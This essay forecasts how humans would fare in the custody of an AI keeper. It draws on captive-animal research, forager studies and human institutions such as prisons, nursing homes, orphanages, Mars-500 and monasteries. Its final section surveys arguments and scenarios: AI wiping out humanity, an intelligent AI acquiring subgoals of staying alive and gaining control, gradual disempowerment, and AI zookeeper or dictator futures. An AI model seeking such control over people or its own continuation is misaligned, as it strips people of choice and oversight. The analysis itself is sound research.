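Moving camp accounts for little of the walking hunter-gatherers do. *The ecological and evolutionary energetics of hunter‐gatherer residential mobility* (Hamilton, Lobo and colleagues, 2016) estimates that they move an average of about 158 or 174 km a year between camps, depending on the data used. This is close to the distance predicted for a 60 kg mammal from the yearly migrations of other species. A Hadza adult walks about 4,000 km a year, so if the Hadza are typical, camp moves make up only about 4% of the total. A keeper could easily reproduce the walking with a treadmill, but this would leave out the decision to live somewhere else.

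Foragers often decide to change camps, for social reasons as well as for food. Any Hadza may join another camp at any time, according to *Evidence against the “anomalous-is-bad” stereotype in Hadza hunter gatherers*, and *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* reports that they move about six times a year. Their reasons include visiting friends and family, finding better foraging and easing social tensions peacefully, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology. A keeper who assigned people to homes would take away their usual way of ending a quarrel.

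A well-fed person might still want to travel, even though Wood and colleagues estimate that more than 95% of the trips they recorded were for food, water or firewood. Polar bears also travel to find food, and many of them pace in zoos where they are fed every day. Nobody can learn from people who still need to make these trips whether they would lose the motivation to travel once the need was gone.

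### Brains, food and company

Humans have extremely large brains for their bodies, and parrot species with relatively larger brains show more stereotypic behaviour in captivity. But no parrot's relative brain size comes close to a human's, so without a test in primates, a forecast for humans has to extend the trend far beyond the parrot data. The trend could level off, or it could reverse if a sufficiently intelligent animal can occupy itself with conversation, stories or mathematics in a bare room.

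People also do a lot of work to get their food. Kelly describes how foragers in the western United States gathered pine nuts. They pulled down green cones with a hooked stick, roasted them until they opened, cracked out the nuts, hulled them, and tossed them in a tray to separate the shells. They also had to decide where to do each job, because carrying whole cones back to camp wastes effort unless the camp is very close. Hunting is even harder. Hadza hunters kill something on only 27% of trips, and Ju/'hoansi hunters in southern Africa on 23%.

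The way humans handle food loosely resembles that of the parrots that damage their feathers. The parrots and browsing animals that have trouble in captivity work on food with their mouths, while people mostly use their hands, tools and planning. Mellor and Mason list food handling as untested in other primates. If humans share the risk, a keeper could reduce it by letting people grow, choose and cook their own food.

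The available evidence on social life comes from the comparison of 24 zoo primates, in which hair-pulling was more common in species that live in larger groups. Marlowe puts the group size of warm-climate foragers at about 26, compared with 40 for chimpanzees and 34 for bonobos. By group size alone, people should be at less risk than either ape.

Human company is unusual in two ways that group size doesn't measure: people change companions often, and they spend much of the day apart. From one year to the next, Hadza live with only about one in five of their previous campmates, and each year they interact with about a fifth of all Hadza who still forage. *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates* describes bands of the Ache in Paraguay as stable for months but not years. The median distance between two Hadza from the same camp was about 300 metres, compared with 23 metres in a troop of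 olive baboons that Wood and colleagues used for comparison. On a typical day, the ground covered by two Hadza campmates overlapped by only 4%, compared with 35% for two baboons, so the campmates had news to exchange in the evening.

A keeper who housed people in permanent groups of 30 would match the natural group size and still remove most of their social life.

### Pace of life and breadth of habits

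Humans live long lives but have children close together. *Reproductive cessation and post-reproductive lifespan in Asian elephants and pre-industrial humans* (Lahdenperä, Mar and Lummaa, 2014) compared 1,040 timber elephants in Myanmar with 5,336 women born before 1850. All had reproduced at least once. About 41% of the women lived to 70, compared with 9% of the elephants, but the women gave birth every 2.7 years on average and the elephants every 6.0. Marlowe's foragers also wean their children at a median age of 2.5 years, compared with 4.8 in chimpanzees.

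A survey that measured pace of life by longevity found that zoos lengthen the lives of slow-living mammals less than those of fast-living ones. Humans are slow-living by that measure, so they should gain relatively little from custody. Foragers could still gain a lot, since a median of 45% of forager children die before the age of 15. People in prosperous countries would gain much less, because vaccines, clean water and hospitals have already removed most of that danger. An AI system might develop better medicine, but people could take it without living in the system's custody.

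Humans vary widely in what they eat and where they live, but this breadth may not help them in captivity. In Marlowe's forager societies, gathering provides from none to 90% of the diet and fishing from none to 95%. Foragers have lived in almost every environment on land. *Humans permanently occupied the Andean highlands by at least 7 ka* dates year-round settlement of the high Andes to at least 7,000 years ago. In parrots, however, neither a broad diet nor a wide choice of habitats made a clear difference in captivity. Marlowe also attributes the human spread to technology. People coped with the cold by making clothes, boats and harpoons, and that ability is different from tolerating surroundings they are not allowed to change.

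### Settled living

Most people have lived in settled communities for thousands of years. Even among foragers, Marlowe classes 25% of societies as sedentary, mostly on the Pacific coast of North America, where people caught and stored salmon. Farming then let settled populations spread across most of the world. If staying in one place harmed humans the way small enclosures seem to harm polar bears, the damage should be obvious in every village. The settled population has grown from a small minority to billions.

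Settlement can also change the travel ratio greatly. If a farmer walks 5 km a day and seldom leaves an area of 5 km², which is about 8 km around, the ratio is 0.63, between those of the mink and the coyote. An analyst would predict that people do well in captivity if she took farmers as the human norm, but badly if she took the Mbendjele. Marlowe writes that human societies vary so much in behaviour that they are "more like different species". A single ratio for all humanity may therefore mean very little.

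Some settled people still cover long distances. Hunters in ten settled Baka villages in Cameroon averaged 16.5 km per trip, according to *Hunting territories and land use overlap in sedentarised Baka Pygmy communities*. Men in an Old Order Amish farming community in Canada took about as many steps a day as Hadza men, and the women took more than Hadza women. City dwellers are better evidence that people can do without long journeys on foot. In Pretoria, women walked 2.9 km a day and men 3.9 km.

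What the history of settlement shows about humans depends on why itinerant carnivores pace. If they miss the travelling itself, that history is good evidence that humans are different. If they miss making decisions, it is much weaker evidence about how people would fare in custody, because a villager who never moves still decides what to plant, whom to visit and whether to leave. Some settled people, such as serfs and slaves, could not leave, but their survival shows only that people can live and have children under another's control.

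### Whether humans domesticated themselves

Some researchers think humans have already gone through something like domestication. According to the self-domestication hypothesis, evolution favoured less aggressive people over many generations, and humans acquired other features of domestic animals along with the milder temperament. If so, humans might resemble farmed mink more than wild ones.

The physical evidence comes from changes in the skeleton. *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication* (Kimbrough, Myers and Robson, 2021) lists lighter bodies, shorter faces, smaller teeth, smaller differences between the sexes and a smaller skull capacity, all of which appeared late in human evolution. For genetic evidence, *Self-domestication in Homo sapiens* (Theofanopoulou, Gastaldon and colleagues, 2017) reports a statistically significant overlap between the parts of the genome that show signs of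 selection in modern humans and those that do in several domesticated species. The overlap fits the self-domestication hypothesis, but selection could have acted on the same genes for different reasons.

According to *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, biologists long dismissed the idea of human self-domestication because the criteria were vague, nobody had proposed a mechanism, and people applied the concept only to humans. The paper argues that work over the last 20 years has answered many of these objections. The mechanism it proposes is that members of a group conspired to kill the most aggressive individuals. Benítez-Burraco, Clay and Kempe (2020), in *Self-Domestication and Human Evolution*, support the general idea but say it still needs better models of how culture and biology affected each other.

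Shilton, Breski and colleagues (2020), in *Human Social Evolution*, reject the comparison with domestic animals. They argue that human evolution looks more like that of other social mammals, and that selection favoured emotional control and flexibility. A domesticated animal in custody may feel little urge to resist its keeper, whereas a person with good emotional control may feel the urge and hide it, and so could be miserable while looking calm.

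Even if the self-domestication hypothesis is right, it concerns how people treat one another, not whether they would tolerate a keeper who controlled their food, homes and company. Elephants provide a rough check, because *Elephants as an animal model for self-domestication* proposes that they domesticated themselves too. If self-domestication prepared a species for captivity, elephants should be among the easiest animals to keep. Their survival in zoos has improved greatly, but many still have bad feet and show stereotypic behaviour. One disputed example can't settle whether self-domestication protects a species in captivity, but this one gives no reason to think it does.

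### How far the animal trends apply to people

All these scores depend on a trend across other species also holding for humans. One reason to think it might is Marlowe's finding that foragers resemble social carnivores more than apes in several ways. He compares them with African wild dogs, which also travel far, have large ranges and share food. By his figures, wild dogs have a travel ratio of about 0.07, close to the lower estimate for the Hadza. Wild dogs are among the mammals that gain the most lifespan in zoos, yet Bandeli and colleagues report that about 75% of those born there die before adulthood. If wild dogs are a fair guide, a species like ours could do very well in captivity on one measure and very badly on another.

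The apes are a reason for more caution. Marlowe's figures for gorillas, 1.1 km a day in a range of 24.4 km², give a ratio of 0.06, which is lower than the wolf's, yet gorillas breed readily in captivity. Breeding is not the outcome the ratio predicts best, so captive gorillas may still be restless, but a low ratio clearly does not mean that a primate will do badly in every respect.

In zoo primates, pacing is linked to the distance a species travels each day. *Recommendations for Abnormal Behaviour Ethograms in Monkey Research* suggests that their pacing may come from a frustrated motivation to range. The Hadza travel 11 km a day, far more than the 3–5 km of chimpanzees, so humans would be at high risk on this measure. Among carnivores, however, daily distance does not predict pacing. Primates and carnivores therefore give different reasons for concern about humans, and their agreement supports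 that concern less than it first appears to.

The trends also leave most forecasts imprecise. The typical size of a prediction error, as a share of the original spread between species, is roughly:

remaining spread = √(1 − R²)

The travel ratio accounts for 44% of the variation in pacing among carnivores other than polar bears, so knowing a species' ratio reduces the typical error in predicting its pacing by about a quarter (√0.56 ≈ 0.75). The ratio accounts for 16% of the variation in deaths of young, which reduces the error by about 8%. In parrots, knowing brain size reduces the error in predicting whole-body stereotypic behaviour by about 10% beyond what the model's other variables achieve. These errors are for predictions about another carnivore or parrot, and would presumably be larger for a human.

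Finally, the carnivore studies predict only how long affected animals pace, but a distressed person might drink, argue or stay in bed instead. A forecast for humans therefore has to cover distress in general, which makes it more useful but harder to test.

The confidence levels in the table are judgements that take these problems into account.

| Trait | Where humans stand | What it suggests for custody | Confidence |
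|---|---|---|---|
| Itinerant lifestyle | Ratio of about 0.06–0.23 in mobile foragers, but many societies are settled | Risk of distress if people cannot choose where to live | Low to moderate |
| Relatively large brain | Far beyond any parrot or carnivore tested | Risk if life offers few problems to solve | Low to moderate |
| Food that takes skill | High, but with hands and tools rather than the mouth | Slight risk, which cooking and gardening might remove | Low |
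| Sociality | Small groups whose members change often | Risk if the keeper decides who lives together | Low to moderate |
| Slow pace of life | Long lives, though with short gaps between births | Little extra lifespan for people who are already safe | Moderate |
| Broad diet and habitat | Among the broadest of any animal | No clear protection | Moderate |
| Settled living | The norm for thousands of years | Resilience to staying in one place | High |
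| Self-domestication | Disputed | No reliable protection | Low |

Together, the scores suggest that people in AI custody would probably survive well and could adapt to living in one place. The main risk is that they would no longer decide where to live, whom to live with and what to work on, as they are used to doing. If this forecast is right, people in institutions should do worse as staff take over more of their decisions, even when food, medical care and living space stay the same.

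## Checking the forecast against people already in full care

Prisons, nursing homes, orphanages, monasteries and simulated spacecraft all provide for people and control much of how they live, so they allow a rough check on the forecast. The check is rough because none of them is the same as AI custody, and people seldom end up in them at random.

### Prisons

Prison is the human institution most like a zoo, since staff decide where people sleep, what they eat and whom they live with. In *The Effect of Incarceration on Mortality* (2024), Norris, Pecenco and Weaver used Ohio records from 1992 to 2017 to test whether prison shortens life. They found that people's risk of death halved while they were in prison, with far fewer murders, overdoses and deaths from natural causes. In the long run, imprisoned defendants also outlived similar defendants who stayed out of prison.

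Norris and colleagues got the first result by following the same people before and after release, so differences between prisoners and other people can't explain it. But release is itself dangerous. *Death and disappearance* (Sykes, Chavez and Strong, 2025) cites a study of parolees in Washington state whose risk of death was 3.5 times that of other residents, and 12.5 times in the first two weeks after release. Deaths in the weeks after release are therefore a poor guide to how long prisoners would have lived if they had never gone to prison. The comparison with similar defendants avoids this problem.

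Whether prison protects people depends heavily on what they would have faced outside. Sykes and colleagues describe work by the sociologist Evelyn Patterson, who found that prison lowered the death rate of Black men in the United States and raised that of white men. Black men faced more danger outside, including from guns. Violence doesn't fully explain the difference, because cancer deaths show a similar split. According to *Disparities in cancer prevalence, incidence, and mortality*, Black men in North Carolina's prisons died of cancer at 0.7 times the rate of Black men outside, while for white men the figure was 1.5. This is again the problem of the reference population, since a prison can lengthen the lives of people from dangerous or medically neglected places without being a healthy place to live.

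Some prisons don't lengthen life. *All-cause and cause-specific mortality during and following incarceration in Brazil* reports 423 deaths a year per 100,000 men in closed prisons, compared with 321 among men of similar ages outside. The prisoners were about a tenth as likely to die in traffic, but more than twice as likely to die by suicide or violence and seven times as likely to die of tuberculosis. Crowding people together also means that one mistake can harm them all. By July 2020, COVID-19 had killed 79.4 per 100,000 people in Texas prisons and 11.8 per 100,000 in the state's general population, according to *The health impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic on adults who experience imprisonment*. In Brazil, though, the recorded COVID-19 death rate was lower inside prisons than outside.

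The survival advantage in prison may not last after release. Patterson also found that among New York parolees, each extra year in prison was associated with 15.6% higher odds of death and about two fewer years of life. *Association of Incarceration With Mortality by Race* (Bovell-Ammon, Xuan and colleagues, 2021) followed 7,974 Americans from 1979 to 2018. Black participants who had been incarcerated died at a 65% higher rate than those who had not, while other participants showed no such difference. So the group that benefited most while in prison may also have been harmed most afterwards. These associations may not be causal, because people who serve long sentences differ in many ways from those who serve short ones or none. The Ohio comparison uses more similar groups and points the other way, but it covers only one state.

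Prisons also look best when judged by survival. In 2012 the psychiatrists Seena Fazel and Katharina Seewald pooled surveys of more than 33,000 prisoners in 24 countries. About 10% of the men and 14% of the women had major depression, and nearly 4% had a psychotic illness. Many had been ill before they arrived, so we can't tell from the surveys how much of the illness was caused by prison. Sykes and colleagues add that prisoners' bodies tend to age faster than other people's. Prisoners who live longer than they would have outside are therefore rather like the king penguins, which live longer in zoos even though their bodies age faster there.

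American prison deaths are also undercounted. A Senate inquiry found that at least 990 deaths in custody in 2021, 341 of them in state prisons, were not reported to the federal government. Survival figures are therefore not enough to judge a keeper by unless we also know who collected them.

### Nursing homes

Nursing homes offer a more direct test of whether losing the power to make decisions harms people. *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), by the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin, reports an experiment in a Connecticut home. At a meeting on one floor, the home's administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves, and gave them choices to make and a plant to look after. At a meeting on another floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents. These residents got plants too, but nurses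 looked after the plants, as the Skeptic's *Hotels and houseplants* points out. The residents who were given responsibility became more alert and active than the others, and reported greater well-being.

The study's design was weaker than its fame suggests. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, the researchers assigned the treatment by floor, so they randomized only once. A kinder nurse or a livelier group of friends on one floor could have produced the same result. The database also lists only 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51%.

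The follow-up a year and a half later made the study famous, because fewer people had died on the floor with more responsibility: 7 of 47, or 15%, compared with 13 of 44, or 30%. Rodin and Langer first reported this as a clearly significant difference. In 1978 they published a correction, after which it no longer met the usual standard. An ordinary test of two proportions shows why:

z = (0.295 − 0.149) ÷ √(0.22 × 0.78 × (1/47 + 1/44)) ≈ 1.7

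Here 0.22 is the share of all 91 residents who died. A z of 1.7 gives a p-value of about 0.09, and even this overstates the evidence, because the test treats the residents as independent when they lived together on two floors. The difference may be real, but the study doesn't establish it.

The correction has barely changed how people tell the story. Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010) still said that plants and choices had helped the residents live longer. The McKnight's article *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* reports that Langer later made a similar claim in a conference speech, and describes psychologist James Coyne's harsh re-examination of the study.

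Later experiments were also small. The one in *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* had 14 residents in each group. Like Langer and Rodin's, it combined real choices with an encouraging message, so it could not show which of the two mattered.

In a more informative experiment, published in 1976, Richard Schulz assigned 40 residents individually to four groups. The first group chose when a student visited and for how long. The second had the same visits and knew when to expect them but couldn't choose, the third had visits at random, and the fourth had none. Residents who could choose did better than those with random visits or none, but no better than those who simply knew when the student was coming. For these residents, predictability seems to have helped as much as control. When Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on them two to three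 and a half years later, the two groups that had benefited had declined sharply since the visits stopped, while the others had stayed stable. With about ten people in each group, this evidence is tentative, but it suggests that giving people something to look forward to and then taking it away may be worse than never offering it.

### Children without a lasting carer

The best-designed human study is the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, when Romania still kept many abandoned infants in state institutions. *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* describes such institutions as often having many children per caregiver, highly regimented days, and long periods when the children are left alone. The researchers recruited 136 children aged about 6 to 31 months from six institutions in Bucharest. According to *Stress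 sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, they drew names from a hat to decide which children would go to trained foster families and which would stay. They also recruited 72 children who lived with their own parents.

At age four and a half, children assigned to stay in the institutions had an average IQ of about 73, compared with 81 for those assigned to foster care and 109 for children living with their parents. Foster care helped, but it closed less than a quarter of the gap. Twelve years after the trial began, the fostered children also had more normal brain activity than those assigned to stay. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that the fostered children were less irritable than the other group at 16.

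The two groups did not stay separate, because the researchers did not stop anyone from leaving an institution and many children later moved in with families. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about age 12, children in the trial had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives in institutions. This mixing probably makes the trial understate the harm of staying in an institution. Dropout could bias the results in either direction. *Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability*, a study of the participants at about 18, included only 89 of the original 136. *Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment*, a survey of the evidence, assessed six of the project's reports and found some risk of bias in all of them.

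Adults controlled the lives of both groups, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of control. It shows that food, shelter and supervision are not enough for an infant. Besides attachment to one person, a foster family gives a child more talk, play and stimulation, so the trial can't isolate the effect of attachment. People born into AI custody would need whatever the foster families supplied.

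### Crews who volunteered

In June 2010 six men entered a sealed set of modules in Moscow for the Mars-500 experiment and stayed for 520 days, the length of a return trip to Mars. They had 550 cubic metres of space, limited food and water, and a schedule of maintenance, exercise and experiments directed by mission controllers. They were healthy, aged 27 to 38, and had trained together. They were paid and could leave whenever they liked.

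All six stayed to the end. Basner, Dinges and colleagues gave them weekly questionnaires and recorded their sleep and movement with wrist monitors (*Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, 2014). On average the crew reported little depression or stress, but four of the six had psychological distress, disturbed behaviour or both. One man reported symptoms of depression, mostly slight, in 93% of weeks. Another developed lasting insomnia and made most of the crew's errors on a test of alertness. Two more reported almost no distress, but one of them drifted onto a 25-hour day and the other began sleeping in the daytime. The men also became less active, and *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* notes moderate insulin resistance in the second half of the mission.

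The crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only eight with one another. Basner and colleagues suggest that more autonomy might reduce the friction. This pattern fits the forecast, since the crew quarrelled mostly with the people who gave the orders. But two men reported 85% of the conflicts, so the pattern may reflect their temperaments as much as mission control's authority over the crew.

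An earlier simulation in Moscow went less well. Its crews had not known one another or trained together, and one man left on day 63, probably because of a conflict at a New Year's party. He could solve the problem by leaving, much as a Hadza family does by moving to another camp.

Nobody can reach or leave most Antarctic stations for months in winter, but most crew members cope. In a study of 313 men and women who had wintered at two American stations, Lawrence Palinkas and colleagues found that about 5% had developed a psychiatric disorder. These people had passed a screening and chosen to go, and they knew when the first plane would arrive in spring. Such people can evidently bear being unable to leave for a winter, but a lifetime of it would be very different.

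### Monks and nuns

Members of religious orders are the best human example of a long life under strict rules. Their order sets the hours for sleep, meals, prayer and work, and they give up marriage and most private property. The demographer Marc Luy compared the records of 11,624 Bavarian monks and nuns between 1890 and 1995 with those of the general German population. In recent decades the monks outlived other men by several years, while the nuns lived about as long as other women or slightly longer. Nuns outlived monks by roughly a year, a much smaller gap than between women and men in the general population.

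Monks seem to live longer mainly because they avoid things that shorten other men's lives, such as heavy smoking and dangerous work. If so, the cloister protects monks much as a zoo protects a deer, and it has less to protect nuns from. If the main reason were that orders accept healthy people, nuns should have a large advantage too.

Monks are the hardest case for the forecast, because they give up most decisions about their daily lives and still live long. But they chose to join, and perhaps that one free choice is enough to make a lifetime of obedience bearable. Or perhaps those who could not bear it left, and the records of lifelong monks cover only people whom the life suited. A fair test would require following everyone who entered, including those who left, and asking how they were.

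### Nomads who settled

If humans resembled polar bears, nomads should suffer when they settle. The Rendille and Ariaal of northern Kenya herd camels, cattle, sheep and goats, and many of them have settled in towns and farming villages since the 1970s. In *Seeking Alternative Livelihoods in Northern Kenya*, Fratkin, Nathan and Roth followed 488 children under nine for almost three years in the 1990s, in one nomadic community and four settled ones. The nomadic children were taller and heavier for their age. They also had fewer days of diarrhoea and colds, although they lived further from clinics and clean water. The exception was fever, which was most common among the nomads in 1995.

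The children's diet explains much of the difference. Nomadic children drank up to three times as much milk as settled children, whose families relied on maize meal. *Sedentism and child health among rendille pastoralists of Northern Kenya* (Nathan, Fratkin and Roth, 1996), an earlier survey of 174 children, found about as much malnutrition in both groups in a wet year. In a drought year, when the nomads' animals still gave them milk, malnutrition was significantly worse among the settled children. Settled children also live closer together, so infections spread more easily.

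Settling also brought benefits, including schools, vaccinations, markets and a steadier supply of food. *Sedentarization, seasonality and economic differentiation* (Fujita, 2002) found that settled mothers consumed less protein but more energy, and suffered less in the lean seasons. Poverty also complicates the comparison. Many families settled because drought or raids had taken their herds, so some of the settled children might have been worse fed wherever they lived. And because the comparison included only one nomadic community, anything unusual about it would look like an effect of nomadism.

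None of these families was in custody, but the Bodi of south-west Ethiopia came closer to it when the government forced some of them into planned villages and gave them food aid. *Sedentarization and Child Health* (Keestra, Kabalo and colleagues, 2025) compared 40 resettled families with 35 still in cattle camps, 6 to 18 months after the move. The children's growth did not differ consistently between the two groups. Resettled families were less likely to have given a child animal milk in the past day (66% against 89%) and more likely to report a recent case of diarrhoea (60% against 34%). A year may be too short for such changes to affect growth, and 106 children are too few to reveal a small effect.

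The harm these studies found came through milk and infection, which a competent keeper could fix. The studies give no sign that staying in one place is itself bad for people, though nobody measured whether the settled families missed moving.

### What the better cases have in common

| Group | Provision | Control by others | Company | Purpose | Consent | Free to leave | How they fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
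| Prisoners | Nearly full | Very high | Assigned | Little | No | No | Longer lives inside for some US groups, shorter in Brazil; poor mental health |
| Nursing-home residents | Nearly full | High | Assigned | Often little | Varies | Rarely in practice | More alert with more choice; effect on survival unproven |
| Children in Bucharest institutions | Basic needs | Total | No lasting carer | Not applicable | No | No | Much worse than children in families |
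| Mars-500 crew | Full | High | Trained together | Strong | Yes | Yes | All finished; two of six untroubled |
| Antarctic crews | Full | Moderate | Screened colleagues | Strong | Yes | Not until spring | Most cope |
| Monks and nuns | Nearly full | High | A community they joined | Strong | Usually | Yes, at a cost | Monks outlive other men; nuns much like other women |
| Settled Rendille and Ariaal | Partial | Low | Family and neighbours | Earning a living | Often under pressure | Yes, with enough animals | Children less well fed; better schooling |
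| Resettled Bodi | Partial | Moderate | Family and neighbours | Farming | No | Unclear | No clear change in growth after a year |

People in full care do best where they agreed to the arrangement, share a purpose, and have company they chose or at least trained with. Having their needs met doesn't explain the difference, since prisoners and Mars-500 volunteers both had that. Nor does the amount of control, since monks live under stricter rules than many nursing-home residents. The forecast therefore needs to be corrected to account for consent. Losing everyday decisions seems tolerable for people who decided to give them up, and the evidence of harm is mostly about people who had no say.

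The table can't show which of these conditions matters most, because they nearly always occur together. People who consent usually have a purpose and a way out, and prisoners lack all three. Antarctic crews show that people can manage for a time without a way out, but no group in the table shows how people fare with a strong purpose and no consent. Conscripts and people born into closed religious communities might provide that evidence.

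The contrast looks larger than it is because the groups were selected differently. Many of the people courts send to prison are already ill, addicted or in danger, while space agencies and polar programmes reject such people. Unhappy members leave religious orders, and in Kenya poor families were the most likely to settle. Only the Bucharest trial and the nursing-home experiments decided at random who received which treatment. They provide causal evidence that infants need far more than physical care and that old people may benefit from choice or predictability, though the evidence about old people is thin.

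### Differences between individuals

Six men in the same chamber reacted in very different ways, and each man's reaction stayed much the same throughout. Basner and colleagues calculate that stable differences between the men accounted for 55% of the variation in their questionnaire answers. All six lived in the same conditions, so the study could not measure the effect of a better or worse chamber, and the 55% figure does not show that temperament matters more than conditions.

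Some of the differences may reflect what the men were willing to admit. Before the mission, they took a test of how much people present themselves in a flattering light. The man who reported depression scored lowest by a wide margin, and two of the others, including one who reported almost no distress, scored highest. An AI keeper that relied on questionnaires might find problems mainly in the people who were frank about them.

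Antarctica provides better evidence on which traits help. In 2000, Palinkas and colleagues published a study of 657 American men who had wintered there between 1963 and 1974. Those who coped best tended to be less anxious and less outgoing than the rest, and to want less affection from others. They also tended to be less conscientious, perhaps because orderly people find it frustrating when a polar winter upsets their plans. But these traits, the men's backgrounds and the features of the stations together explained only 9–17% of the variation in how well the men did. Screening people on such traits would therefore improve a group's odds of coping well, but would still misjudge many individuals.

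Nuns have much the same food, housing and medical care, but their outlook in youth still seems to matter to how long they live. In 2001 Deborah Danner and colleagues scored the positive emotion in short autobiographies that 180 American nuns had written at an average age of 22. In old age, the lowest-scoring quarter died at about 2.5 times the rate of the highest-scoring quarter.

A trait that helps in one way of life may hurt in another. Eisenberg, Campbell and colleagues (2008), in *Dopamine receptor genetic polymorphisms and body composition in undernourished pastoralists*, studied 65 nomadic and 87 settled Ariaal men. They compared men with and without a variant of DRD4, a gene that affects how brain cells respond to dopamine. Nomads with the variant had an average body mass index of 18.0, compared with 17.3 for those without it. Among settled men, those with the variant averaged 17.7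 and those without it 18.2. All four averages are underweight, so a higher figure means better nourished. Only 20 of the nomads carried the variant, and results for single genes in samples this small often fail to hold up. If the pattern is real, men who are well suited to nomadic life may fare worse than others in settled life.

Space agencies can choose calm, self-contained people for a crew and reject everyone else. Full custody of a whole population would include the people they reject, as well as people like the two men who reported most of the conflicts on Mars-500.

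## Allowing for an AI keeper unlike any zoo

Abbots, prison officers and zookeepers are human, so they get tired, run short of money and can't watch everyone at once. An AI keeper might have none of these limits, and it might have goals that no human keeper has had. The forecast so far, that people would live long lives but miss making their own decisions, doesn't account for these differences.

### Whether AI systems would keep people

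The forecast matters only if AI systems would keep people alive, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on AI risk, think they would not. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that if people rush to build an AI smarter than humans, it will most likely consume the Earth's resources for some purpose of its own and wipe humanity out.

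Another page, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, explains the reasoning with an imaginary AI that values symmetry. Human bodies are symmetrical and people make wheels, but the AI could get more symmetry by turning the same atoms into something else. Even if its idea of symmetry required human bodies, it could do better by cloning the most symmetrical person alive and storing the clones with as few resources as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI will keep people healthy and free only if it cares about them at least a little for their own sake.

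This is a good argument against relying on people's usefulness to an AI. It does not settle whether developers could build an AI that cares about people. Yudkowsky and Soares think a race to superintelligence is unlikely to produce such an AI, but the symmetry example can't show that.

Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, is more hopeful. He sees no obvious reason for a sane being to kill others that do not threaten it, and points out that even selfish humans set land aside for wildlife. He adds that an AI might treat people well in the hope that a more powerful successor would treat it well. He admits he has no empirical evidence for any of this.

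*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could also slide into something like custody without any AI deciding to keep them. Economies and states serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems did that work better, firms and governments that still relied on people would lose out to those that did not, and the firms and governments that remained would have less reason to look after anyone. The paper compares this with states funded by oil instead of taxes, which tend to answer less to their citizens. In the worst case, people would be like cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI will keep advancing without interruption. An interruption might give people time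 to notice what they were losing.

A gradual slide into AI care would also make consent hard to judge. A monk takes a vow that covers the rest of his life. But someone who lets an AI system choose her job one year and her neighbours ten years later might agree to each step without agreeing to the overall arrangement.

### Kinds of keeper

The physicist Max Tegmark describes 12 possible futures with advanced AI in *Life 3.0* (2017), and Conn (2017) summarises them in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. In three of them, an AI has power over people but keeps them alive. Van Belle rates how good each would be from the human point of view.

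| Scenario | What the AI does | What people think | Van Belle's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zookeeper | Keeps some people around | They feel like zoo animals and lament their fate | Very bad |
| Benevolent dictator | Runs society and enforces strict rules | They know the AI is in charge, and most approve | Good |
| Protector god | Maximises happiness while preserving people's feeling of control | Many doubt that the AI exists | Very good |

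The ratings seem to depend more on how people feel than on how much power the AI has, since the protector god is nearly omnipotent. Van Belle does not object to a zoo as such, and he also imagines an AI setting up a "zoo" or Garden of Eden in which people live happily. But Tegmark's scenarios stipulate how people feel, so they cannot help predict whether a real population under strict rules would approve or lament.

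Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, has proposed a keeper with maternal instincts, which he wants developers to give AI. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that any intelligent AI would soon acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He does not expect people to be able to dominate such a system, and the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that Hinton has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence, but thinks more powerful AI is inevitable.

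A baby can bring its mother by crying, which is a kind of control, but she decides what it eats, where it sleeps and whom it meets, so its life closely fits the definition of custody. Hinton's analogy puts adults in the baby's position and leaves out that children grow up. He has kept making the proposal, and TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes his explanation that "you can't fire your mother". That may make people safer from a takeover, but it also removes the freedom to leave, which the Mars-500 crew and most monks and nuns had.

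In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) asks what people would have left to do if everything went well and they lived in a "solved world", where no practical task needed human effort. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom sees the loss of paid work as the lesser problem, because people could fill their time with art, sport and conversation. The deeper problem is that even self-improvement would become pointless, because tiny robots could exercise people's bodies while they slept and an AI could write knowledge directly into their brains.

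Like people in custody, people in Bostrom's utopia could find that nothing depended on what they did, though they might still govern themselves. Bostrom's answers to this problem include intense pleasure, the appreciation of beauty, and "artificial purpose", meaning challenges that an AI designs for people to tackle. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never works out how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning.

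### More space, novelty and individual care

Zoos have little land and money, which limits the space they can give an animal. Van Belle thinks a sufficiently advanced AI would need only a negligible part of its resources to keep people well, and could give them parts of the Earth or stations in space. But the AI might not do this even if it easily could. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems might compete with people for land and energy, and could make even necessities unaffordable.

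If the AI provided generously, people should live longer and more comfortably. It could also tailor conditions to each person. Mission control could not have run a separate mission for each of the six Mars-500 men, but an AI might give one person constant company and leave another alone. A forecast for the average human would then matter less, because nobody would have to live in conditions designed for the average person.

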